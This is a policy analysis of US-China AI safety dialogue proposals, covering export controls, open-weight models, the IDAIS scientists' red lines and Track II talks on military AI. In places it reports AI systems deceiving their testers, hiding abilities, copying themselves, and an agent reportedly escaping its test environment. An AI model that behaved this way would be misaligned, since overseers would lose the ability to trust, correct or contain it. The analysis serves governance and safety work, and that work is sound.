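The proposals differ most over export controls. Wang and Zhu distinguish traditional security, which is mainly military, from non-traditional security, which includes crime and terrorism, and they expect more agreement on the second. They class the misuse of export controls as non-traditional because it could disrupt the global supply chain for AI. An American organiser who accepted "non-traditional security" as the easy half of the agenda would therefore also be agreeing to discuss chip controls.

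Xiao leaves export controls off the agenda but asks both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a dialogue. This would give the talks some influence over American policy even though nobody would discuss it there. MacCarthy and Schonander keep the controls out of the talks entirely and leave Congress and the administration free to tighten them. But they also say Washington should not use safety talks to hold back Chinese models, which is the job of export controls.

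Forecasts of what is feasible can be too cautious about military topics. Wang and Zhu thought that arms control for AI was out of reach in the short term, and they noted that the United States had dropped a passage on human control of nuclear launches from its own 2023 declaration on military AI. Ten months after their article appeared, Biden and Xi both affirmed the principle of human control of nuclear launches. The statement had no means of verification, so Wang and Zhu were right about arms control in the strict sense, but more agreement was possible than their article suggested.

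Other authors disagree about whether to include military uses. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, recommended sharing test standards and leaving security out of the talks, partly because military AI systems were rare and testing affected far more civilians. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) listed official talks on military AI as an option, building on the nuclear statement. Kimmel's former officials also rated nuclear risk as a feasible topic. An earlier agreement on a subject seems to make people more willing to try it again, even when the subject is military.

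MacCarthy and Schonander would keep Chinese access to American models off the agenda, which complicates talks on the other subject the former officials favoured, fixing flaws in open-source software. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos model had found previously unknown software flaws. The company shared the model with selected organisations so that they could protect their systems, and the project grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese. MacCarthy and Schonander accept that access might help Chinese institutions defend themselves, but think the idea is too toxic in Washington to discuss.

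However, the two countries could cooperate without sharing access to the model. Americans could run it on code that both countries use and publish the repairs. The two sides would still have to agree on who is told about a flaw before its repair is ready, because anyone who knows about it can exploit it.

Xiao's list also includes a group of subjects she calls systemic risks, such as child protection and AI's effects on jobs and education. She thinks these may be the least sensitive subjects and the easiest way to show goodwill, yet she puts misuse ahead of them. Her order makes sense if the talks are meant to deal with dangers that neither country can handle alone.

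### A model from the sea

Godek and Elmgren propose a dialogue in which the two sides would write shared definitions of AI risks and incidents, routinely exchange information, set up procedures for warning each other, and meet after an incident to review it. Officials, technical specialists and company representatives would work in subgroups under a coordinating group.

They base the structure on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers meet to discuss safety in the air and at sea. They conclude from such cases that the two countries can keep talking if meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some practical value. The maritime talks do seem to have practical value, since they let officers discuss how to avoid a collision in disputed waters even though they don't settle who owns those waters.

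The agreement is more than 25 years old, according to the South China Morning Post, but China suspended the talks in 2022 in retaliation for Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. VOV World reported that the working group, which had last met in December 2021, met again in Honolulu. An AI dialogue modeled on these talks would probably have similar gaps, and a two-year gap matters much more for AI than for rules about ships.

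Elmgren and Koh proposed reducing this danger by putting civilian agencies in charge, because political shocks tend to disrupt military contacts first. They also proposed limiting the channel to shared risks, such as malfunctions, theft by third parties, loss of control and non-state misuse. The later proposal includes the armed forces through subgroups. That probably makes the dialogue more fragile, but it could then address the accident that Xiao worries about, in which one side mistakes the other's faulty system for an attack.

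These proposals are less independent than they look in a table. Elmgren co-wrote both of the institute's pieces and was also one of the three travellers whose Institute for Security and Technology essay put loss of control first. Both Chinese agendas come from Tsinghua, and MacCarthy and Schonander published theirs with Brookings, which runs a dialogue with Tsinghua's CISS. Some of the agreement among the proposals may come from people having talked to one another.

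### Why non-state misuse heads most lists

Xiao puts misuse by terrorists and criminals first, and it does well in Kimmel's poll. It was also the Trump administration's starting point. After the May 2026 summit, Treasury Secretary Bessent said the talks would seek ways to ensure that "nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models", Semafor reported. Even Chris McGuire, who doubts that Beijing will negotiate in good faith, accepts in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that a terrorist's biological weapon could be catastrophic for both countries.

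Terrorism is an attractive topic because both states are potential victims of a third party, so neither has to admit fault. Talks about autonomous weapons soon turn to what each army is building, and talks about loss of control may sound like criticism of one country's laboratories.

Under the heading of non-state misuse, Xiao suggests that the two governments identify types of critical infrastructure to protect and draw up voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable cyber activities. Terrorists would ignore a voluntary list, so these measures make more sense as restraints on governments. Delegates who took up this topic could therefore still end up discussing each other's hackers.

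Talks about crime can also become political. Wang and Zhu want joint action against criminals and terrorists partly to protect "political stability". American delegates would gladly help stop a poisoning, but would not want to help find the author of a banned pamphlet. An organiser can avoid much of this disagreement by naming the specific harm in the agenda item, such as AI assistance in making a pathogen, instead of writing "misuse".

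Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, proposes that the United States and China start with a narrow exchange, comparing how they test models for extreme risks, including how to organise the teams that try to make a model misbehave. They would not share the prompts that draw out sensitive data, or specialist knowledge in fields such as biology. Singer thinks such a conversation has become possible because China now does more of this testing. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has run its own tests for extreme risks, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said its results resembled his company's.

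### The open-weight difficulty

Preventing misuse means controlling who can use a dangerous model, or at least what they can do with it. A company that runs a model on its own computers can refuse requests, watch for suspicious users and close their accounts. Once the company publishes the weights, it can do none of this, and users can train away the model's refusals.

Elmgren and Koh's proposal lists the emergencies that would justify contacting the other government, including the theft of a frontier model's weights by non-state actors, followed by the weights' uncontrolled spread. This is awkward because a developer that publishes the weights of an equally capable model makes them available to the same actors, yet this is treated as a product launch rather than an emergency. The comparison matters only if the published model is dangerous, but talks on misuse are supposed to address exactly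 that case.

Limits on publishing AI models would hurt Chinese companies more than American ones. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that almost all of China's models are open, and that the aim is to embed them widely in technology at home and abroad. Many of the leading American models are closed. A rule against publishing models above some level of capability would therefore deprive Chinese developers of a large part of their strategy, but might barely affect their main American competitors. Adding such a rule to cooperation against misuse would turn what looks like an equal gain into a bargain in which China gives up more.

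Cai Cuihong of Fudan University would include cyberattacks, fraud and loss of control on the agenda, but warned against using AI security as an excuse to treat open models as a security threat, according to a May 2026 summary in AI Safety in China. Xiao recalls the alarm in Silicon Valley when the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model close to the American frontier. A debate followed in Washington over whether Chinese firms had copied abilities from American models, and Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions.

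Open models may also help with defense. Xiao cites an incident in which an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped during testing into an environment belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An open model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain it. A Chinese delegate could fairly use the incident to ask why the agenda treats open models only as a danger, though one incident doesn't show that they do more good than harm.

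American policy is divided as well. A 2024 report by the Biden administration recommended no restrictions on open-weight models, and the Trump administration's 2025 action plan encouraged American ones. But officials have considered extra security reviews of Chinese ones, according to Xiao. If an American delegation asked China to stop publishing open-weight models, it would have to explain why its own government wanted American companies to publish more of them.

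MacCarthy and Schonander therefore recommend joint technical work on making open models safer, with no pressure to close them. Nobody has solved this problem, and both countries would benefit from a solution. This is a sensible place to begin, but it postpones the question of what a developer should do in the meantime if a test shows that its model would help a terrorist. Without proposing a general ban, two delegations could discuss which test results should delay publication. If they cannot discuss even that, the talks will mainly produce better safeguards for closed models, which terrorists can easily avoid by using open ones.

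### What the talks are for

Much of the disagreement over which subjects to discuss reflects disagreement about what the talks should achieve. MacCarthy and Schonander want government experts to exchange good practice without either side making concessions, following the parallel approach that Matt Sheehan proposed.

Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, argues for ruling out bargains because making AI safe requires sustained effort on a problem that keeps changing, and a government that agreed to try only in return for chips would make a half-hearted effort. If chips are all that Chinese officials want to discuss, Sheehan would walk away from the talks.

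Sheehan doesn't assume that either side will tell the truth. American officials can't simply trust that China is testing for some danger, but they can often tell from a long technical conversation whether the other side has thought seriously about it. Sheehan suggests deciding which methods to share by weighing safety against capability. A technique that made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable would probably be worth giving even to an adversary. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody can measure either percentage, but the comparison is more useful than a rule against sharing anything that makes a model any more capable. Sheehan treats binding agreements as a bonus and admits that the approach may not be enough.

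MacCarthy and Schonander present agreed constraints as McGuire's aim for the dialogue, but in his own essay he leaves them for later. He thinks an effective agreement is currently unattainable, so the first talks should be narrow and lay the groundwork for one. Meanwhile, the United States would tighten its export controls and try to extend its lead to 18 or 24 months, from the eight he estimated before the May summit. He argues that if China fell that far behind, it would see some benefit in limits on American AI and would fear being caught if it cheated.

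The argument is weakest in assuming that falling behind would make China more willing to accept limits. Kimmel draws the opposite lesson from nuclear weapons, where China appears to be building towards parity instead of negotiating from behind, and considers this the closer parallel to AI. McGuire himself describes how Beijing long refused to agree to substantive arms control, in years when its arsenal was much smaller than America's. The lead may also be hard to extend. In October, China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) cited a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the top Chinese models trailed by about 3% on benchmark scores, down from 9% in May.

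The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) also leans towards restraint, but would raise the subject in the talks straight away. Others want to keep limits out of the talks. *AI Dialogue with China*, from the American think tank R Street, warns that talks can drift into treaties that bind only the honest party. Its main examples are the 1922 naval treaty, which Japan left in 1934 after others had planned their fleets around it, and the 1972 ban on biological weapons, which the Soviet Union secretly broke on a huge scale. Inspectors could measure a battleship, but no equally simple measure exists for AI. This is a strong argument against signing limits that nobody can check, and also a reason to work on verification, which R Street doesn't pursue.

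The analyst Paul Triolo, whom MacCarthy and Schonander quote, sees the dialogue as a "crisis management mechanism". The governments would agree on red lines for AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity, autonomous military escalation, model theft and use by non-state actors. This goes well beyond a crisis hotline, and MacCarthy and Schonander think it is more than the next phase can deliver. Red lines are constraints, so Triolo's position is closer to McGuire's long-term aim than the term "crisis management" suggests. R Street, by contrast, accepts crisis channels because they don't limit what American companies can build.

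An agenda is easier to choose once the organiser has settled the purpose of the talks. Talks to exchange good practice need engineers and subjects such as test design. Talks about constraints need people who understand verification, and will eventually have to cover chips. Talks about crisis management need agreed definitions of an incident and officials with the authority to respond at any hour. By November 2026 the governments had chosen a mixture of these purposes. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Bessent expected an exchange of testing methods alongside the agreed incident channel.

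### Does Beijing gain just by talking?

Some American sceptics think China benefits from talks while conceding nothing. Kimmel sets out their argument that slow negotiations preserve the status quo, which is often what Beijing wants. They also argue that talks let Beijing look responsible and may delay binding rules, and that it has a poor record on earlier cyber and trade promises. Senator Richard Blumenthal told Semafor that he expected a dialogue to involve intellectual property theft. McGuire says Beijing has treated AI talks as a way to obtain the technology it needs to catch up.

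Kimmel calls these fair points but doesn't accept that they make cooperation hopeless. Export controls can stay in the economic channels. The two sides will never agree on censorship, so Washington should protect itself at home and promote American AI abroad. But some dangers threaten both countries, and China would be acting in its own interest by cooperating on them.

This reply works well for pathogens and terrorism but is less convincing on delay, because a government can sincerely fear terrorists and still prefer slow talks to a quick agreement. Kimmel acknowledges that both sides may want to talk and do nothing, and suggests starting with easy exchanges of information that grow into real technical and political cooperation. A fixed date for the first exchange would help show whether the talks were producing anything.

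Former American officials offer another answer in Chow (2026), *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. They say that talks give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. That argument may reassure a sceptical senator, but it would also give a Chinese official who read it good reason to say less, because China would be making what Guest and Williams meant by unintended disclosures.

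Whether talks disadvantage the United States depends mostly on what it gives up to hold them. Elmgren and Koh recall that China has sought concessions before joining earlier channels, and think the best protection is for both governments to fear the risks about equally, so that neither can demand concessions for attending. Xiao's request for a pause in new sanctions before a meeting is modest and would apply to both governments, but it is the kind of concession the sceptics have in mind. If Washington didn't time its sanctions decisions around the talks and Beijing came anyway, the sceptics could object to little except the time spent and the risk of leaks.

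## What the scientists' dialogues discussed and signed

Chinese and Western scientists have signed a joint statement at each of the five International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). These statements record what some experts from rival states have agreed on, whereas polls and written proposals can only predict what they might agree on. Loss of control was central to the first four meetings, and the fifth was about terrorists and criminals.

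### From alarm to red lines

Four scientists started the series: Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University. They invited colleagues to a first meeting at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. ITU dates the meeting to 18–20 October 2023, and the resulting statement came out on 31 October, just before the British government's AI Safety Summit. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), published by Russell's research centre, reproduces the text and lists nineteen signatories. The signatories warned that AI might soon help terrorists develop weapons of mass destruction, and that future systems might escape human control.

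The signatories asked governments to register every model above some level of capability, including open-source copies, and to monitor large data centres. Independent auditors would examine developers, and developers would spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Any system that crossed a red line would have to be shut down immediately, along with all its copies. But the signatories didn't say where the red lines were, and it is hard to see how anyone could shut down every copy of an open-weight model that thousands of people had already downloaded. They also didn't mention military AI or chip exports, or explain how one government could check on another.

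At the second meeting, in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, the scientists defined five red lines in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

| Red line | What the signatories ruled out | What they left unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Replication or improvement | A system that can copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help | How closely a person must be involved if AI does most of the work |
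| Power seeking | Actions that "unduly" increase a system's power and influence | What counts as undue |
| Weapons | Systems that substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction | How large an increase is substantial |
| Cyberattacks | A system that can carry out seriously damaging attacks by itself | Whether governments' own cyber weapons are exempt |
| Deception | A system that can consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines | How the people it misled would find out |

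Three of these lines forbid an ability as well as an act, so a model that could copy itself would cross the line even if it never did. This is cautious, but it means a developer could cross a line just by training a model. By April 2026 the scientists were reporting that some frontier systems could carry out attacks that used to take specialists weeks. Those systems were at least close to the Beijing line on cyberattacks, and no government had stopped developers from building them.

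The Beijing signatories proposed a way to enforce the red lines. A country would get access to global markets only if an international audit found that its domestic rules met a common standard. The signatories left American chip controls out of the statement, but their own proposal would also restrict trade, and scientists from Chinese universities and companies signed it. Perhaps those scientists objected less to trade restrictions in general than to restrictions that one country imposes alone.

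On the second day they presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads. The officials "expressed enthusiasm", according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, an account from FAR.AI, an American non-profit that helped with the series. This is weak evidence, because expressing enthusiasm at a private meeting did not commit the officials to anything.

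### From red lines to ways of checking them

The third meeting took place in Venice from 5 to 8 September 2024, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, the organisers' record of the series. Its sessions covered early-warning thresholds, AI safety institutes, verification and international governance. FAR.AI's *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) adds that participants concentrated on how to enforce the red lines set in Beijing.

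IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) proposes that each country have an authority to deal with AI incidents. These authorities would agree on common rules for registering models and reporting accidents. They would also set early-warning thresholds, levels of capability at which a model might be nearing a red line. Models below the threshold would need only limited testing, but for those above it, developers would have to submit a *safety case*, a quantitative argument that the system's design is safe. Engineers commonly write safety cases in other safety-critical fields. The scientists wanted more than tests because tests can reveal dangers but can't rule them out.

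To check the safety case, the signatories suggested first giving independent auditors access to a developer's staff, systems and records. States might later use similar methods to check each other's claims, including declarations of large training runs, perhaps with mechanisms built into AI chips. Ordinary inspections can expose many secrets, so the signatories also asked for research into methods that protect them.

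The Venice scientists discussed chips as part of verification, but not who should be allowed to buy them. They were open about wanting to keep such disputes out, and asked states to treat AI safety as a cooperative area "distinct from broader geostrategic competition". This is the usual argument for a narrow agenda, and experts from both sides endorsed it in writing. They didn't explain how to maintain the separation once inspectors needed to know how many chips a country had.

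The fourth meeting, held in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025, dealt mainly with AI systems that deceive people. Participants included Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped make modern AI possible. The signatories said that some systems had already shown the "capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) notes that the earlier statements had described such risks as largely in the future.

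The Shanghai signatories asked developers to provide safety assurances and called for research on systems safe by design. They also wanted verifiable red lines for actions that AI must never take, and an international body to coordinate standards and checks. Red lines for behaviour should be easier to verify than the limits on ability set in Beijing, because an inspector can look for attempts at self-copying but will struggle to prove that a model couldn't copy itself if it tried. A model that behaves well only when watched could pass either kind of check. Neither the organisers' summary nor Concordia AI's account mentions chip controls or military uses, though either could have left them out.

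Interest in verification has also grown outside the series. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong proposes that scientists in the United States, China and elsewhere work out together which capabilities to test, what evidence to require before release, and how outsiders could check a system without seeing its weights. Dong expects the technology to remain political even so, since people will still argue about where to put the red lines.

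### The turn to misuse in London

The fifth meeting, at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026, dealt with cyberattacks and biological weapons rather than continuing the work on verification. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) prints the statement in English and Chinese. The signatories mention loss of control only near the end, where they say people should take the growth of AI-enabled cyberattacks as a warning of this and other later dangers.

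The scientists chose cyberattacks as a topic because they thought the danger was imminent. They predicted that within a year, attackers with minimal resources would have some capabilities that only states used to have. They wanted governments and developers to agree on levels of cyber capability that would trigger testing and, if necessary, a delay before release. They also wanted a "legal compact" because they didn't think voluntary promises were enough. In biology, they asked for mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and similar material. They also proposed tiers of oversight for AI, modelled on the safety levels of biological laboratories.

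The London statement is also much more realistic about open-weight models than the one from Ditchley Park. Nobody can withdraw a published model, so the signatories wanted any delay to come before publication. They also asked developers to remove dangerous biological knowledge from the training data, which may slow its spread even after anyone can download the model. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) names Yao and Zhang among the signatories. So at least some eminent Chinese scientists will support holding back a dangerous open model, a step MacCarthy and Schonander thought Washington should not press the Chinese government to take. Yao and Zhang are academics, though, and Chinese companies that depend on publishing their models may disagree.

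The London text contains no red lines and no proposal for states to check one another. It also leaves out cyberattacks by governments, but its English and Chinese versions define non-state actors differently. The English version defines them as individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities that intend to misuse AI and are able to do so. The official Chinese translation defines them as actors without government authorisation. A private hacker working for a ministry might therefore count as a non-state actor under the English definition but would not under the Chinese one.

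The two versions give different figures for what is at stake. The English text refers to trillions of dollars and millions of lives, while the Chinese refers to hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. This is probably a translation error that the scientists missed even though they wanted to agree, so officials who borrow the text should check both versions.

### Why loss of control suits a room of scientists

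Scientists from rival states can discuss loss of control comfortably, partly because no one has to accuse a government. If a model misled its testers, for example, delegates can treat that as an engineering failure that might happen in any laboratory.

The harm could also cross borders. If an American system copied itself onto Chinese servers, China would have a problem no matter how carefully it had regulated its own companies.

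Scientists can also argue from the same evidence. Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), whose advisory panel has members nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, including China. The panel gives technical feedback and doesn't endorse any policy, so a Chinese expert can accept the findings without accepting a Western proposal. In May 2026 CICIR, one of China's oldest foreign policy think tanks, cited the International AI Safety Report in an essay on relations with the United States. According to AI Safety in China's summary, CICIR warned in the essay that losing control of AI could cause nuclear, biological, financial and other crises.

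Chinese laboratories produce some of the shared evidence. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework with red lines and early warnings for self-replication, strategic deception and uncontrolled AI research by AI systems, and for cyberattacks and biological and chemical risks. An accompanying report tested 18 leading models against it. Several of these subjects match the red lines from Beijing, so an American researcher could compare results with Chinese colleagues without first having to agree on definitions.

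Loss of control is still not a neutral subject, because limits meant to prevent it would affect the two countries unequally. A ban on AI systems that improve themselves would restrict whichever country was closer to building one. If American companies are ahead, they would give up more, which would matter to a government that worries about relative gains. The scientists could leave this problem to others because what they signed was not binding.

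### Presenting warning signs in China

Three days after the London meeting ended, three Americans arrived in Shanghai to talk about loss of control. Steven Kelly of the Institute for Security and Technology, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network and Karson Elmgren of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy spoke at the Shanghai Forum at Fudan University and at a forum on globalisation in Beijing. Kelly is a retired FBI agent who worked at the White House, and Beall used to direct AI strategy at the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. Their visit is a useful second case because two of them came from national security rather than AI research.

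Beall drew on Western and Confucian philosophy to argue for restraint. Elmgren explained technical ways to supervise systems that are too complex for people to watch unaided, such as using several layers of monitoring and other AI systems. Kelly presented *indications and warning*, a method intelligence agencies use to avoid surprise. Analysts decide in advance which signs would come before an attack, then look for them. Kelly's institute has adapted the method to loss of control over AI.

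This is a promising way to put the subject on an agenda, because two delegations could list warning signs, such as a model hiding its abilities from testers, without revealing anything about their own models. Reporting a sign when it appears is harder, because the report may disclose how capable a government's AI is. The delegations would therefore also have to agree on how much detail a warning should contain.

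The travellers talked privately with researchers, officials and people from industry, and concluded that there was a basis for structured dialogue. However, they were arguing for engagement, and they published their account just before the summit between Presidents Trump and Xi. They don't report what any Chinese participant said about the warning signs, and the visit produced no joint text. The visit shows that Americans can present the subject at prominent Chinese forums, but not that anyone there adopted the method.

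Chinese institutions had already shown some interest. In July 2025, two Tsinghua centres, including CISS, co-hosted a workshop in Shanghai with Concordia AI, the Carnegie Endowment and two Oxford groups. The workshop covered early warning and crisis coordination for advanced AI and was held under the Chatham House Rule.

### Whether governments take the danger seriously

One objection is that scientists find loss of control more interesting than governments do. In 2024 some Chinese scholars called talk of human extinction partly science fiction. Officials who agreed would have had little reason to discuss it at a rare meeting.

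Chinese officials have since taken up the subject, at least in public. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang said that humans should always control AI. Zheng Nanning, a computer scientist who had briefed the Politburo on AI three months earlier, warned there that AI that directs its own training could develop beyond what humans can predict or control. An official from China's main economic planning agency also confirmed that the government had supported the founding of the China AI Safety and Development Association. This coalition of Chinese institutions presents itself as the counterpart of other countries' AI safety institutes. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, called its creation a pivotal moment but expected it to face substantial challenges at home and geopolitical tensions.

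Xi's speech at the same conference in July 2026 is the strongest evidence. He called for China and other countries to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" and for AI to remain always under human control. He also wanted technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems, which resemble the emergency measures the scientists had proposed in Venice. The quotation comes from *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) by MIRI, an American research institute that worries about superhuman AI. MIRI collected statements that show China's willingness to cooperate, so its list isn't a balanced sample. But WAIC's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026) uses much the same language and also calls for early warning and lasting human control.

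It is less clear what Xi meant. Contributors to DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of commentary from Stanford University, know of no earlier time he specifically mentioned loss of control of AI. But they doubt that China's leaders share the main worry of AI safety researchers, which is systems with goals that people didn't intend. An essay published the day before the speech in the Communist Party's main theory journal suggested a broader idea of human control that includes preserving people's judgement and power. A Chinese official who accepted "human control" as an agenda item might therefore want to discuss people relying too much on chatbots.

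There is less evidence of official American interest. The only evidence of the administration's effort to monitor runaway systems is second-hand, from the three travellers' mention of a Wall Street Journal profile of Treasury Secretary Bessent. Bessent's own stated aim for the official talks in May 2026 concerned misuse by non-state actors. At that point, loss of control was easier to find in Chinese policy experts' writings than in his public description of the talks. An American organiser may therefore be wrong to assume that the Chinese side is the one that needs persuading.

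It is unclear how much the scientists contributed to any of this. They did have access to senior officials. During his 2025 visit, Hinton met Politburo member Chen Jining and a vice minister of science and technology. But according to Concordia AI, the official summaries of those meetings don't list the risks they discussed. The rapid improvement of AI could also have worried Chinese leaders without any help from the scientists.

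### Who signs, and what disappears

A more serious objection is that the statements may show only that the organisers invited people who already agreed. Six names appear on all four of the first statements: Bengio, Yao, Russell, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, Adam Gleave and Fynn Heide. Gleave runs FAR.AI. Heide runs the Safe AI Forum, which organises the series, and co-wrote the organisers' guide with Guest and colleagues. Someone who thought loss of control was nonsense would have had little reason to attend and even less reason to sign a statement.

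Many of the same people also produced other evidence about what rivals can discuss. Saad Siddiqui, who led the comparison of American and Chinese policy documents, signed the Venice and Shanghai statements as a member of Heide's staff. Robert Trager, who co-wrote the 2025 report on verification, signed the Beijing, Venice and Shanghai statements, and the Oxford institute he directs co-hosted the London meeting. Xudong Pan of Fudan University signed in Shanghai and contributed to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026). Because of this overlap, similar recommendations in these sources are not fully independent.

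Some signatories came from outside academia and had more to lose by signing. In Beijing they included Zhang Peng, head of the Chinese AI company Zhipu, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, signed three of the statements. Two signatories in Shanghai came from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which advises on policy and helps set standards. Their support suggests that the statements didn't offend the Chinese government, though it is far from official agreement.

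A signed statement contains only what the participants agreed to include, so the absence of chip controls from the Venice statement could mean that nobody mentioned them or that the participants discussed them and couldn't agree. Changes between statements sometimes hint at what was discussed. At Ditchley Park and in Beijing, the scientists wanted developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. In Venice they asked only for research funds that would grow to a "significant fraction" of global spending on AI research and development. Somebody may have objected to the one-third figure, or the drafters may have preferred the new proposal.

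Organisers can record more of the discussion if they don't require everyone to sign. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026), a report on discussions in Athens in 2025, lists red lines that had notable support but not full consensus. Like the Beijing statement, the list covers loss of control, weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks, but it adds lethal autonomous weapons, military escalation and human rights. The participants were different, so the longer list doesn't prove that the IDAIS scientists discussed the additional subjects and dropped them. The organisers of a closed dialogue could publish a similar list, without names, beside the signed statement to show which subjects the participants had raised but could not agree on.

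## Dialogues that took up military uses and chip controls

The scientists in the IDAIS series have signed no statement on chip exports or military uses of AI. Other unofficial groups have discussed both subjects for years, and some of their participants have also taken part in IDAIS. Fu Ying, who signed three of the IDAIS statements, also led the Chinese side of a dialogue that began by discussing weapons.

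### A dialogue that began with weapons

After Tsinghua hosted a forum with a special session on AI in July 2019, people from Brookings asked Fu, who chaired CISS, whether the two institutions could hold talks on AI and national security. Xiao Qian of CISS recounted this at a public event in January 2025, transcribed in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025). Chris Meserole, who helped to start the dialogue at Brookings, said at the event that the organisers chose this difficult subject because both countries were investing in military AI, trusted each other very little, and had almost no contact on the matter. He also thought that norms against the spread of nuclear weapons had begun between the two superpowers before other countries adopted them.

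The teams met in Beijing in October 2019, in Munich in February 2020 and online that October, and kept the talks confidential until December 2020. Fu and Allen (2020), in *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI*, then published an essay each. John Allen, a retired Marine general, was president of Brookings and led the American team. He listed four subjects:

- *Off-limits targets*: whether AI weapons need new limits on what they may attack, or "AI-free zones" where nobody may use them.
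- *Off-limits data*: what data armies may use to train these weapons, and whether countries should agree not to corrupt each other's data.
- *Proportionality and human oversight*: how to stop AI weapons from escalating a conflict that neither side wants.
- *Norms*: what part the two countries should play in writing international rules.

The question about corrupted data is the least familiar. An attacker who tampered with an enemy's training data could make the enemy's weapon mistake a hospital for a barracks. Civilians would die, and the army that owned the weapon would probably get the blame.

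Even this dialogue set aside a worldwide ban on autonomous weapons. Fu wrote that a ban would be hard to agree on and slow to negotiate, and that the militarisation of AI was almost inevitable. She preferred to apply existing international law to the weapons. Gardels, in *The U.S. and China Can Stop AI Warfare Before It Starts*, praised this as practical. He was not a neutral judge, since he co-founded the Berggruen Institute, one of the dialogue's two funders. Even so, a dialogue about a ban would have needed different participants and might not have reached a second meeting.

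### What both teams agreed, and what only one of them wrote

According to Allen, both teams affirmed in 2020 that armies should use AI weapons in line with international law, especially the rules that they attack only military targets and don't cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain. The teams also affirmed that the weapons should operate under "appropriate human oversight or control" and that the two sides should keep talking.

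Fu's essay contains much more, including proposals she attributes to the Chinese experts alone. They proposed grading weapons on five levels, from semi-automated to fully automated, so that governments could specify how much human involvement each level requires. They also wanted rules on how armies collect and label training data. Fu later called for an inclusive international committee on AI governance, as Zheng reported in *China-US relations*. Allen mentions neither the grading nor a committee.

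Fu wrote that both sides agreed on the need for military restraint, then wrote that countries should prohibit decision-support systems "not cognizant of responsibility or risk". Read literally, that could ban all the software that now advises commanders, since probably none of it is cognizant of responsibility. Allen reports no such ban, but an official who read only Fu's essay might think that American experts had accepted one.

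The same difficulty came up in April 2024, when each institution described the first nine rounds. CISS's *China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Interim Report* (2024) lists shared worries about unpredictable systems, biased algorithms, and hackers and terrorists who get hold of AI. It also announces a working group on scenarios, which would simulate typical military uses, look for points of failure, and develop rules for AI weapons and procedures for a crisis. Brookings reported agreement on international law and human oversight. It added that people must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons, but the CISS report doesn't mention nuclear weapons.

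The teams probably did agree on the nuclear point, since Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the same principle seven months later without apparent difficulty. CISS may have been more careful about what it published. The two accounts also differ about the glossaries. CISS counted 25 terms with a "joint interpretation", while Brookings said the teams had not tried to write shared definitions. An organiser who wants to know what the teams in a dialogue agreed should therefore read both sides' accounts and rely mainly on what appears in both.

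### The papers on governing military AI

Two members of each team wrote under their own names for Brookings' *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*. The collection has no agreed text, but it is much more specific than the earlier points of agreement.

Melanie Sisson of Brookings starts with a simple model of a crisis. A technical failure or a government's decision leads an AI system to act, the action does harm, and the injured country responds, perhaps with AI systems of its own that could also fail. Governments can't deal with every possible trigger at once, so Sisson suggests three ways to rank them. They could multiply the probability of each event by the seriousness of its effects, count the foreseeable scenarios that involve each kind of system, or start with the systems closest to deployment.

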